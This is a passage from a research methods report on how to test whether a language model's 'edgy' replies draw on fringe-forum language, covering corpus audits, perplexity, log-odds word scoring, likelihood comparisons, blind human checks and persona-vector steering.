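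C4 is a poor guide to other corpora, though. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked for extremist text in Dolma and found five Kiwi Farms documents in a random sample of 200,000. They put Dolma at about 5 billion documents, not counting code. If the sample is representative, Dolma contains around 125,000 Kiwi Farms documents, though with only five found, the true number could easily be anywhere from 40,000 to 290,000.

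Google built C4 from a single crawl and discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4 has 365 million documents with that rule and 395 million without it. Forum threads were probably overrepresented among the 30 million documents the rule removed.

Finding a page in a web crawl doesn't show that a model was trained on it, because developers discard most of a crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first rounds of filtering for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, cut the number of web documents from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion.

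*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) shows how to check whether a corpus contains a particular page. The researchers checked whether text from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages, had reached FineWeb, a filtered corpus built from many crawls. They searched 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 of the pages they were tracking. They found one maze page, whose timestamp matched the original capture to the second. The same check would work for a forum thread.

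Researchers also need to search the version of the corpus that the model was trained on. The original Dolma included a large collection of Reddit posts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven parts of OLMo 2's main pretraining mix, and none is a Reddit collection. Nikolaev and Mattheis's figures describe the original Dolma, so they may not apply to OLMo 2 or Olmo 3.

### Classifying a random sample

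Domain counts find only the forums that someone thought to list. A random sample draws from the whole dataset, but the result depends heavily on what the researchers count.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored two corpora of about eight million documents each: WebText, on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. They counted a document as toxic if the Perspective classifier gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being rude or disrespectful. By that definition, 4.3 percent of WebText was toxic, compared with 2.1 percent of OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive subreddits when it built WebText.

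OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data both consist of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3 percent, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit has since banned or quarantined (put behind a warning). Gehman and colleagues also traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents to links on the quarantined subreddit The_Donald. These figures count the pages that members of those communities shared, not the posts they wrote.

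Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web crawl that most open corpora start from. The detectors flagged 4.02, 5.24 and 6.38 percent of the pages. These similar totals are limited evidence that the detectors agree. The detector that flagged 6.38 percent counted pages with at least three terms from a list of hateful expressions, and would have flagged 17.78 percent with a threshold of one term. Many of the sites that another detector flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

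Luccioni and Viviano also sorted the pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, a common way of filtering for quality. The neural-network detector flagged 5.77 percent of the most Wikipedia-like third and 5.66 percent of the least Wikipedia-like third, which suggests that hateful pages can be well written.

The most useful of these audits, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), separates kinds of harm. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels distinguish toxic pages, which promote a harm, from topical pages, which report or discuss it. The shares of toxic pages were as follows.

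| Corpus | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activity | Self-inflicted harm | Any toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, and the largest group in FineWeb, self-inflicted harm, consists mostly of pages on extreme dieting and suicide. Only the first two columns are relevant to fringe forums, and together they make up less than 1 percent of each corpus. Even that share is too broad, because "ideological harm" includes health misinformation and pseudoscience as well as political radicalisation, so a page selling a fake cancer cure counts the same as a page of racial conspiracy theory.

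Ideological harm is more common in the two cleaned corpora than in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues note that cleaning removes many shopping pages, which leaves a higher proportion of news and social topics. That probably explains the increase, since an angry political essay resembles good prose more than a page of product prices does, so a filter is more likely to keep it.

On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o caught only 61 percent of the toxic pages about hate and violence and 57 percent of those with ideological harm. The true shares may therefore be higher, but it isn't safe to scale the figures up, because Mendu and colleagues chose test pages that included many harmful and borderline cases. When harmful pages are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the pages a detector flags.

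Nikolaev and Mattheis used the narrowest definition and got the lowest figure, about 1 document in 2,000. They gave four models the same 200,000 Dolma documents and three definitions of extremism, then had GPT-4o mini recheck every document the models flagged. Under one definition, the models flagged between 301 and 1,356 documents each before the recheck. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents flagged in both rounds. She classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech without an extremist narrative. The rest included news reports and ordinary political rage.

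These audits cover different corpora, but their different definitions probably account for most of the gap between 17.78 percent and 0.05 percent. None of the figures measures how much of the text is forum text. To measure that, researchers would have to label each sampled document by where its language came from as well as by how harmful it is. This is hard to do. In Nikolaev and Mattheis's sample, a few documents were conversations among several people, but the corpus had lost the breaks between posts, so each looked like the work of one author.

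The sample also has to be large. If forum documents are as rare as Kiwi Farms documents seem to be in Dolma, about 1 in 40,000, researchers need to draw roughly 120,000 documents for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

### How forum language arrives without the forum

A developer could block every fringe forum and still train on a lot of the language used there. The hateful and extremist documents that Mattheis confirmed each came from a different domain, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample. More came from comments on message boards and general information sites.

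Some copies come from people who oppose the forums. One domain in Nikolaev and Mattheis's sample is an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups, which investigative journalists published to expose the groups. Journalists and researchers also quote forum posts. Nikolaev and Mattheis reprint in an appendix the documents they analysed, so a future crawl of research papers may collect them again. A quotation repeats the words of the original post but usually adds some explanation or criticism, which may teach a model something different.

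People also keep some of their habits when they post elsewhere. *Among Us* (Corso, Russo and colleagues, 2025) studied how users of conspiracy communities on Reddit post in ordinary subreddits about news, humour or hobbies. Classifiers could tell these users from everyone else with an average accuracy of 87 percent. Classifiers trained for individual subreddits did up to 17 percentage points better than a single classifier for all of them, so the users' style seems to change with the setting, and their hobby posts may not sound like a fringe forum at all. But the study suggests that blocking a community's own pages leaves part of its members' style in the corpus.

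Slang can spread beyond the people who invented it. *A Fringe Mainstreamed, or Tracing Antagonistic Slang between 4chan and Breitbart* (Peeters, Willaert and colleagues, 2023) compared the words on 4chan's /pol/ board with those in Breitbart's comment section, month by month, from June 2015 to March 2017. Of 67,605 terms, 2,043 appeared on one site first and on the other later. Breitbart was first with 1,111 and 4chan with 932. Many of the terms were names in the news, which neither site invented, so the coined terms are better evidence of spread. Those that appeared on 4chan first included insults for liberals, a mocking pronoun for transgender people, and names for European countries that implied a Muslim takeover.

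It is hard to know how many of these words travelled from one site to the other, because both groups of users may have picked up a word from a third site. An earlier version of the study, *Travelling tokens* by Peeters, Tuters and colleagues, used 71.7 million 4chan posts and 28.7 million Breitbart comments, and ignored any word that appeared fewer than 200 times in a month. A word that was equally popular on both sites could have passed that threshold on 4chan first because the 4chan collection was larger.

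Terms also moved between sites much less around the 2020 election. From May 2020 to January 2021, only 347 of about 57,600 terms moved, 124 of them from 4chan to Breitbart. That period was less than half as long as the earlier one, which gave words less time to move, but Peeters and colleagues also found few original coinages among them. Slang from 2016 may have spread more widely across the web than newer slang, so an audit should include phrases from several years.

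Breitbart ranks high in C4, but its comments may not be included. Disqus, an outside service, runs the comment section and normally loads it separately from the article, so a simple crawler would probably have saved only the article. The study is better evidence that the language spreads than evidence of which pages brought it into a model.

A domain blocklist therefore misses much of the register. Most existing blocklists are also crude. The URL filters for Dolma 3, which look for banned words in web addresses, removed about 1 percent of the crawl. In *FLUX* (2026), which describes another way of processing web text, a standard list of unwanted domains removed 0.26 percent. Neither filter was designed to target fringe forums specifically.

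### Searching for phrases

Phrase search can find some of the text that the blocklist misses. *Salvaging the Internet Hate Machine* (2020) provides a starting list of terms. The list began with a few extreme terms chosen by experts. Words that appeared in similar contexts across 3.3 million /pol/ posts were then added, and the process was repeated with the new words. An auditor can count how often each term appears in the training corpus and note which domains it comes from.

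Someone then has to read a sample of the hits, because forum users often give ordinary words a second meaning and a search returns both. The reader also needs to sort the real hits into original forum posts, quotations and use by other people. Suppose 1,000 real hits include 50 forum posts, 300 quotations and 650 comments elsewhere by people using the slang themselves. Blocking the forums would then remove only 5 percent of them. Whether the other 95 percent should count as "fringe-forum text" is partly a matter of definition, and the researchers should decide before they start counting.

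### What is possible with closed models

All of this requires access to the training data, which researchers have for Dolma 3 because its developers released the corpus. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training data for GPT-4, as Gizmodo noted, and experts told The Washington Post that many companies don't document their data even internally.

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data usually search a public corpus as a proxy. Nikolaev and Mattheis argue that most general-purpose models have probably trained on the documents in Dolma, because most of it comes from widely used sources such as Common Crawl and C4. That is reasonable for the crawl as a whole but weaker for any particular forum, since each company applies its own filters and may add its own data. A public corpus is an especially poor proxy for Grok's training data because xAI also trains Grok on posts from X. Searching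 a proxy can show that forum text was easily available to a developer, but not that the developer used it.

### Testing familiarity with perplexity

A second kind of test looks at the model instead of the corpus. If a model has learned a forum's language, it should be good at guessing the next word of a forum post. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, where the model gives each token $t_i$ the probability $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ after reading the tokens before it,

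$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. Guessing at random among $k$ equally likely options gives a perplexity of $k$ (*Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, 2026).

If a model gives the tokens of an invented four-token post probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the third token is board slang that was rare in a second model's training data, that model might give it a probability of only 0.01. With the other probabilities unchanged, this one word nearly doubles the perplexity, to about 7.5.

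In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced Paloma, a set of texts for measuring perplexity across 546 kinds of English and code. It includes posts from /pol/, Gab and the "manosphere", a group of message boards and subreddits with a masculinist ideology. They also trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus, including C4 and Dolma, and kept the other conditions the same. Paloma therefore looks like a ready-made test of how familiar a training corpus makes a model with fringe forums.

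The raw scores on those three collections mostly reflect document length. Gab posts are short, so the model has little context to predict from and its perplexity is high. The 4chan and manosphere documents are long threads, and by the middle of a thread the model has plenty of context. A lower perplexity on 4chan than on Gab therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was trained on more 4chan text. Magnusson and colleagues give this warning, and they left the fringe collections out of their headline comparison.

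Formatting can distort the scores even more. One of their models had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers with the typesetting code left in and 14 on a similar collection in another format. Forum threads have reply numbers and odd line breaks, so a model may score badly on them because of the layout alone.

It is safer to compare two models on the same text. Suppose one model scores 18 on a set of 4chan threads and another scores 24, where lower is better, while both score 20 on equally long threads from a gardening forum. The first model's advantage is specific to 4chan, or at least to threads of that sort. Testing both models on rude threads from elsewhere would help show whether the advantage is limited to 4chan. The models should also split text into the same tokens, but if they don't, researchers can measure the average information per byte of text instead.

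An average over whole threads can still hide how well a model predicts slang. In one of the models that Magnusson and colleagues examined, about 5 percent of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total prediction error, because common words occur so often. A model's average could improve because it predicts words like "the" better, even if it predicts slang no better than before. The probabilities of particular slang terms in context would be more useful for this question, and Paloma's tools can measure those too.

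Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a substantial paragraph with the test texts, because they wanted to measure how well the models predicted new text. To find out whether a particular archive was in the training data, a researcher would instead leave such overlaps in and compare the model's perplexity on posts from the archive with its perplexity on similar posts from outside it. An unusually low perplexity on the archived posts would suggest that the model was trained on them.

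A careful comparison of this kind can show that a model is familiar with forum language, but not that an edgy instruction makes the model draw on that familiarity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each word of a forum post from the words before it. The edgy reply depends on how probable forum language is after a polite system prompt with one line about being politically incorrect, followed by a question about eggs. A model could predict forum posts very well and still almost never write like them after such a prompt.

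Researchers can test whether an edgy instruction favours forum language by measuring the perplexity of the same forum-style answer after a neutral instruction and after an edgy one. They would do the same with an equally rude answer that has no forum slang. Suppose the edgy instruction lowers the perplexity of the forum-style answer from 40 to 25 and that of the slang-free answer from 40 to 26. The instruction has then made rudeness much more likely, with little extra effect for forum language. If the perplexity of the slang-free answer fell only to 35, the instruction would be favouring the forum style in particular. The test needs the model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, which open-weight models provide and most closed ones don't.

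## Scoring replies against the language of fringe forums

To decide which of a model's replies to the test prompts sound like a fringe forum, researchers need a description of the forum's language and several other kinds of text to compare it with. They also need to score each reply's wording separately from its claims.

### What the forums' language is like

Most of the research covers 4chan's /pol/ board. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, collected more than 8 million /pol/ posts over two and a half months and searched them for words from a crowdsourced dictionary of hateful terms. They found at least one in 12 percent of the posts, compared with 7.3 percent on 4chan's international board, 6.3 percent on its sports board and 2.2 percent in a sample of tweets. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* includes toxicity scores for its archived /pol/ posts, except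 the few with no text. About 37 percent scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025), in *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, ran a hate-speech classifier on about 477,000 posts, which they began collecting in May 2024. It classed 11.2 percent as hate. That is close to the 12 percent from 2016, but the earlier figure came from a dictionary, which measures something different. The newer figure is also uncertain. The classifier's macro-F1 score, which gives rare categories of hate as much weight as common ones, was only 0.58 out of 1 in earlier tests, and nobody checked its answers against a hand-labelled sample of the 4chan posts. The researchers confirmed that it gave the same answers when they ran it again, but this doesn't show that the answers were correct.

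By all three measures, most /pol/ posts are not especially hateful or toxic. Many of them probably still sound like /pol/, so a description of the board's language has to cover more than abuse. It helps to record four things separately:

- Vocabulary includes in-group words such as "anon" for another poster and "kek" for laughter.
- Formatting includes answering a post by typing its number after two arrow signs, and putting triple parentheses around a name, often as an antisemitic signal.
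- Stance is the writer's attitude to the reader and to outsiders, such as contempt, or the assumption that anyone who disagrees is naive or paid. Hine and colleagues note that 4chan has no "like" button, so users can get a reaction only by provoking a reply, which may encourage inflammatory posts.
- Recurring claims include conspiracy theories about Jewish control and about what the news conceals.

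In *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) offer a way to expand a list of forum vocabulary. They trained word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, on more than 30 million messages from the /pol/ boards of 4chan and the similar site 8chan. Given one forum insult for weak men, the embeddings return other coinages with similar meanings, but also "loser" and "weakling", which people use everywhere. The embeddings therefore show how the boards use a word, but not whether it is peculiar to them.

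The boards also differ from one another. Baele, Brace and Coan (2021), in *Variations on a Theme?*, compared the opening posts on six "chan" sites' /pol/ boards from April to June 2020. All six were preoccupied with race, but 4chan's board talked more about Donald Trump and the coronavirus, and the smaller boards were more extreme. On Neinchan, a dark-web site, the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch was a leading topic. The smallest boards had very little text (63 opening posts from Neinchan against 8,393 from 4chan), so the finer differences are uncertain. Still, because a reply could resemble one fringe forum and not another, it makes sense to score replies against /pol/, Gab and Stormfront separately. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* points to a public collection of 37 million Gab posts that could be used for the Gab score.

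### Why a toxicity score cannot identify a register

Rude text doesn't have to come from a fringe forum. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compared conservative discussion on Reddit with posts on Truth Social, Trump's social network, and found that Reddit was consistently more toxic, so high toxicity would not have been a sign that a post came from Truth Social.

Fringe claims are not always rude either. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) studied followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Voat, a lightly moderated site modelled on Reddit. The QAnon community scored lower for toxicity than Voat's general discussion boards, which scored about the same as /pol/.

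Stormfront posts may be the hardest for a toxicity score to detect. Libby Hemphill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, trained algorithms to tell white supremacist speech from ordinary social media, using data that included about 275,000 Stormfront posts and 510,000 Reddit comments. In VentureBeat's *To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022), she explained that white supremacists avoid profanity, so moderation systems that look for vulgar language miss most of what they write. In her report, she recommends giving profanity less weight and looking for specific linguistic markers, according to Knight-Ingram's *Hate speech in social media*.

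Each reply therefore needs two scores, one for its form (vocabulary, formatting and stance) and one for its claims. The methods below score form. To score claims, a human coder can check the reply against a list of the forum's recurring claims and record whether it asserts, mentions or rejects each one. The coder should apply the same list to other kinds of text, because some of these claims are also common outside the forum.

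Take the invented reply about egg prices: "lol, 'bird flu'. Sure. Four companies own the hens and the news reads out their press release. Stay asleep." Two rewrites can test whether the scores really separate form from claims:

- Same claim, polite form: "A few large companies dominate egg production, and news reports often repeat their explanation unchecked."
- Same form, harmless claim: "lol, 'free range'. Sure. My hens own the garden and I just fill the feeder. Stay jealous."

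The form score should fall for the polite version and stay about the same for the joke about the garden. The claims score should fall for the joke and stay about the same for the polite version. If both scores fall for the joke, the form score is probably measuring the subject of the reply.

### Finding the words a forum over-uses

A simple way to find a forum's distinctive words is to subtract each word's frequency in a comparison text from its frequency on the forum, but this favours very common words, as the tutorial *Classy words* points out. Dividing the forum frequency by the comparison frequency instead favours rare words, because a word that appears once on the forum and never in the comparison text gets an infinite ratio.

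Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a weighted log-odds method that avoids both problems. Let $y_w^F$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in the forum text, and $n^F$ the total number of words there. Let $y_w^C$ and $n^C$ be the same for the comparison text. The method adds $\alpha_w$ imaginary occurrences to each count, more for words that are common overall, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these additions over all words. The difference in log-odds is

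$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_w^F+\alpha_w}{n^F+\alpha_0-y_w^F-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_w^C+\alpha_w}{n^C+\alpha_0-y_w^C-\alpha_w}.$$

It is positive for words that the forum over-uses. Dividing by its approximate standard error gives a score that takes account of how much evidence there is:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^F+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^C+\alpha_w}}}.$$

Suppose a researcher has a million words from /pol/ and a million from ordinary Reddit. She sets $\alpha_0$ to 10,000 and divides it among the words according to their combined frequency in the two collections. Four words from the egg reply might then score as follows.

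| Word | Count on /pol/ | Count on Reddit | $\delta_w$ | $z_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news | 1,500 | 700 | 0.75 | 16.6 |
| asleep | 120 | 40 | 1.09 | 6.0 |
| hens | 3 | 9 | −1.09 | −1.6 |
| lol | 900 | 1,100 | −0.20 | −4.4 |

"Hens" leans towards Reddit exactly as much as "asleep" leans towards /pol/, but it occurs only 12 times in all, so its $z$ is small. *Distinguishing words*, a guide to software for this method, treats a $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant at the 95 percent level. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 2,500 would pass this cutoff by chance, so a stricter one is safer.

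The reply contains two words that /pol/ over-uses, "news" and "asleep". "News" probably scores high because the board discusses politics, so "asleep" is the only real sign of the register, and one word is weak evidence. If the researcher replaces Reddit with a million words of opinion columns in which "lol" occurs ten times, the $z$ for "lol" rises from −4.4 to 15.6. "Lol" then looks like strong evidence of a fringe forum, but it scores high only because columnists rarely write it.

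One short reply can't support much of a conclusion. It is better to pool the replies from each prompt condition, use the same formula to find the words that the edgy instruction adds, and count how many of them the forum also over-uses.

The researcher first has to clean the forum text. Baele and colleagues found "view", "text" and "click" among the most frequent nouns on 4chan, with 524 to 575 occurrences each. These words probably come from a link that readers click to view the full text of a long post. Several phrases about Trump occur about 60 times each, presumably because someone kept pasting the same header into new threads. Counting the threads that contain a word, instead of its total occurrences, reduces the effect of pasted text.

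Cleaning can also remove too much. Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues converted slang into standard English in the posts they scored, so "kek" became "laugh out loud". That may help a hate-speech classifier, but it would erase much of what a register test measures.

### Comparing likelihoods under several sources

A word list ignores word order, so it can't recognize the closing "Stay asleep" as a phrase. A likelihood comparison uses the whole reply. The researcher trains copies of one small base model, each on the same amount of text from a different source, and measures how well each copy predicts the reply. The score $\ell_k$ for source $k$ is the average log-probability per token, which is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, so values closer to zero mean better predictions. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the likelihood ratio between /pol/ ($F$) and another source ($C$) is $e^{T(\ell_F-\ell_C)}$.

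The choice of comparison sources matters more than the formula. Each source should share a feature with edgy replies that isn't specific to fringe forums. The scores below for the egg reply are illustrative and assume it is 30 tokens long.

| Source | What it shares with an edgy reply | $\ell_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| /pol/ posts | The suspected register | −3.10 |
| Ordinary Reddit comments | Casual slang and sarcasm | −3.00 |
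| X posts | Brevity and combativeness | −3.05 |
| Stand-up comedy | Provocation and mock disbelief | −3.30 |
| Opinion columns | Political grievance and distrust of institutions | −3.60 |
| Villain dialogue | Contempt for the listener | −3.90 |
| "Uncensored AI" role-play | Defiance of rules | −4.00 |

If the researcher had used only /pol/ and opinion columns, the difference of 0.5 per token, or 15 over the whole reply, would have put the odds in favour of /pol/ at $e^{15}$, more than three million to one. With all seven sources and equal starting odds on each, Reddit gets about 79 percent of the probability and /pol/ gets just under 4 percent.

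A classifier trained only on forum posts and edited prose mostly learns to tell informal writing from formal writing. Because it has to put every reply in one of those two categories, it would probably label a tweet about football as a forum post too. A finding that edgy replies are "forum-like" therefore means little unless we know what other categories the classifier had.

Odds of millions to one also greatly overstate the certainty, because no small model describes a source perfectly. The researcher should first test the method on real posts that the models haven't seen, to measure how often it identifies the right source.

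Even with seven categories, each reply has to be assigned to one, and it may not fit any of them. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures the distance between human and model text in a given register, then compares it with the distance between two samples of human text in the same register. The same comparison could be used here. If edgy replies are several times further from /pol/ posts than two samples of /pol/ posts are from each other, they don't really sound like /pol/, even if /pol/ is the closest source.

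### Topic, age and length

An edgy instruction may change what the model talks about, and both methods can misclassify that as a change of register. The best protection is to compare texts on the same topic. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of machine-written tweets, used GPT-4o to extract a topic from each human tweet, then fine-tuned models to write the tweet from its topic. A researcher could similarly label forum posts and comparison texts by topic, then compare posts about food prices, for example, only with other texts about food prices.

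Slang also dates quickly. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* lists the words that marked /pol/'s main topics each year. The 2016 list includes the presidential candidates, and the 2019 list includes "cringe", "seethe" and "cope", which have since become common across social media. The text used to train the 4chan and 8chan embeddings also ends in 2019. A word list from that year could flag ordinary teenagers' posts and miss newer forum slang.

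Some slang is deliberately misleading. In September 2016, /pol/ users agreed to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies to confuse automated moderation. Hine and colleagues found that "google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on the board. The burst faded within four days, although usage stayed somewhat elevated. A word list drawn from that week would flag posts about search engines. Drawing the forum text from several years, and the comparison text from the same years, reduces this risk.

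Longer replies are more likely to include a word from the forum list. If 1 word in 100 is on the list, a 20-word reply has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 200-word reply has an 87 percent chance. Assistants often write far more than forum users do, and length also varies between boards. In the study by Baele and colleagues, the average opening post was 45 words long on 4chan and 286 on Endchan. Comparing excerpts of equal length is fairer.

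### How well models imitate a community

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) studied how closely a model can match a community's language when asked to. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image. For comparison, they gave the same model 250 of a community's tweets in the prompt and asked it to write in the community's voice. They also trained a classifier to guess which community a tweet came from, and it was correct for 74 percent of the real tweets.

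The classifier's F1 score was 0.53 on tweets generated by the fine-tuned models and 0.40 on tweets from the prompted one. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. An annotator who knew the subject preferred the fine-tuned version in 248 of 300 pairs. The exception was a community about weight-loss drugs, where the prompted tweets were closer in meaning to the originals.

An instruction to be edgy gives the model no examples and names no community, so its replies should resemble /pol/ even less than the prompted model's do. A weak resemblance is therefore poor evidence that forum text played no part. A strong resemblance would be surprising and harder to explain as general rudeness.

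Newer work mostly agrees. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), models wrote replies on X in English and German. Fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on every measure of similarity, but classifiers could still tell their output from human writing. Classifiers will probably also be able to tell edgy replies from real forum posts, whether or not the model learned from such posts, so their success wouldn't settle where the language came from.

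*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that models often produce an approximation or caricature of a community's style. This is a problem for the log-odds method, because a caricature overuses well-known slang and can score as more forum-like than real forum posts. If edgy replies use board slang at a higher rate than real /pol/ posts, the model may have learned the slang from jokes about 4chan as well as from 4chan itself.

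Replies can match a forum's language on average even when many individual replies do not. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested whether two versions of Google's Gemini could reproduce how 207 Reddit communities react to posts. Giving the models more information about a community generally improved the overall match in tone and attitude, but those gains largely disappeared for individual posts. Edgy replies might likewise match the overall hostility of /pol/ without objecting to the same things its users would. Researchers should therefore also compare replies with real forum posts that respond to the same news.

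*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, the study of models that write rebuttals to toxic Reddit comments, provides the most direct measurement of register. It used software that records more than 130 features of grammar and word form to measure how far the rebuttals were from the comments. The average distance was 29.0 for a model with no extra fine-tuning, 28.8 after fine-tuning on rebuttals alone, and 25.4 when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary Reddit exchanges. The fine-tuned models wrote much shorter replies, averaging 16.8 tokens against 72.8. Length doesn't seem to explain the result, because models fine-tuned without the Reddit exchanges also wrote short replies but were hardly any closer to the comments.

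Training on a community's conversations shifted the model's register towards that community's. The original model never stopped writing like a moderator, even when the prompt included the toxic comment, the earlier conversation and the user's past posts. But that prompt asked for a rebuttal, whereas an instruction to be edgy asks for a change of manner. If such an instruction does move replies towards a forum's register with no examples in the context, the model must have learned that register in training, though not necessarily from the forum itself.

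### Checking the scores with blind human readers

Automatic scores can differ sharply from human ratings. The counterspeech study ranked seven versions of its system both ways, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43 when the raters could see the conversation. The raters judged the quality of rebuttals, not their register, but the result is a good reason to have people check any automatic score.

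For a blind check, researchers can mix edgy and neutral replies with real posts from every comparison source. They remove usernames, post numbers and other identifying details, and hide which instruction produced each reply. Readers then guess where each text came from. Different readers record the claims each text makes, so that an offensive opinion doesn't influence the judgement of style.

The real posts test whether the readers can recognize the forums' language. If they can't tell /pol/ posts from Reddit comments, their judgments of the model's replies are worth little. Readers' familiarity with the forums probably matters more than how many readers there are, since the counterspeech study recruited thousands of online workers and found very low agreement among them. Readers should also be able to answer "none of these". Chu and colleagues asked their annotator only which of two tweets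 was the better match, so a tweet could be chosen without sounding much like the community.

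## Measuring what an edgy instruction changes inside the model

Researchers test for internal overlap between edgy replies and forum text by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token, which researchers treat as a vector. A direction in that vector space can track a trait such as rudeness. If the activations move along a direction whenever the model is rude, and pushing them along it makes the model ruder, the direction represents something close to rudeness.

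Researchers commonly find such directions by choosing a trait and computing a persona vector for it, or by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks the activations down into many features without requiring a trait to be chosen in advance.

### Computing a direction and steering with it

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapts it to base models. The researchers write pairs of prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt called for. They then average the activations at layer $l$ over the tokens of the remaining answers. If $\bar h_l^+$ is the average with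 the trait and $\bar h_l^-$ the average without it, the persona vector is the difference of means:

$$v_l = \bar h_l^+ - \bar h_l^-.$$

Anything the two sets of answers share, such as their subject matter, mostly cancels out.

Steering adds the vector to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_l$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, so $c = 0.5$ is a push half as long as a typical one. A negative $c$ pushes the activations away from the trait.

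Steering is necessary because a difference of means shows only a correlation. An "evil" vector might separate the two sets of answers just because the evil ones were shorter. To check for this, the researchers also steered OLMo-3 7B with random vectors and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. The real vectors changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as these controls did.

The vector for a trait depends on the kind of text it is extracted from, though. The researchers extracted "evil" from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories. Every pair of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Each vector still made the model more evil in all three formats, but the kind of evil differed. Sadism, for example, was rare with the dialogue vector. An "edgy" vector would probably depend on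 the prompts in the same way, so computing several would be worthwhile.

The simplest edgy vector, $v_e$, is the difference between replies under the edgy instruction and replies under the neutral one. One could compare it with a forum vector, $v_F$, the average activation on /pol/ posts minus the average on ordinary posts about the same topics. A high similarity might mean only that both contain rudeness. To remove it, researchers can compute a vector $v_r$ from the rude instruction and subtract the part of $v_e$ that lies along it:

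$$v_e' = v_e - \frac{v_e \cdot v_r}{\lVert v_r\rVert^2}\,v_r,$$

and do the same to $v_F$. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three dimensions and the first is rudeness. An edgy vector of $(4, 3, 0)$ and a forum vector of $(4, 0, 3)$ have a similarity of 0.64, which looks like substantial overlap. Without the rudeness they are $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$, and the similarity is zero.

### How early the directions form

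The tracing study followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only on a model that can already write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off almost as soon as the vector could be extracted, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

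This makes it unlikely that a general direction for malice depends on a large amount of forum text. Suppose 1 token in 40,000 came from fringe forums, which is roughly the share of documents that Kiwi Farms seems to supply in the original Dolma. The model would have been trained on only about 325,000 such tokens by that point. But the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, so the rest of pretraining changed them a good deal. Forum text could have contributed to those changes, and the study didn't test which documents did.

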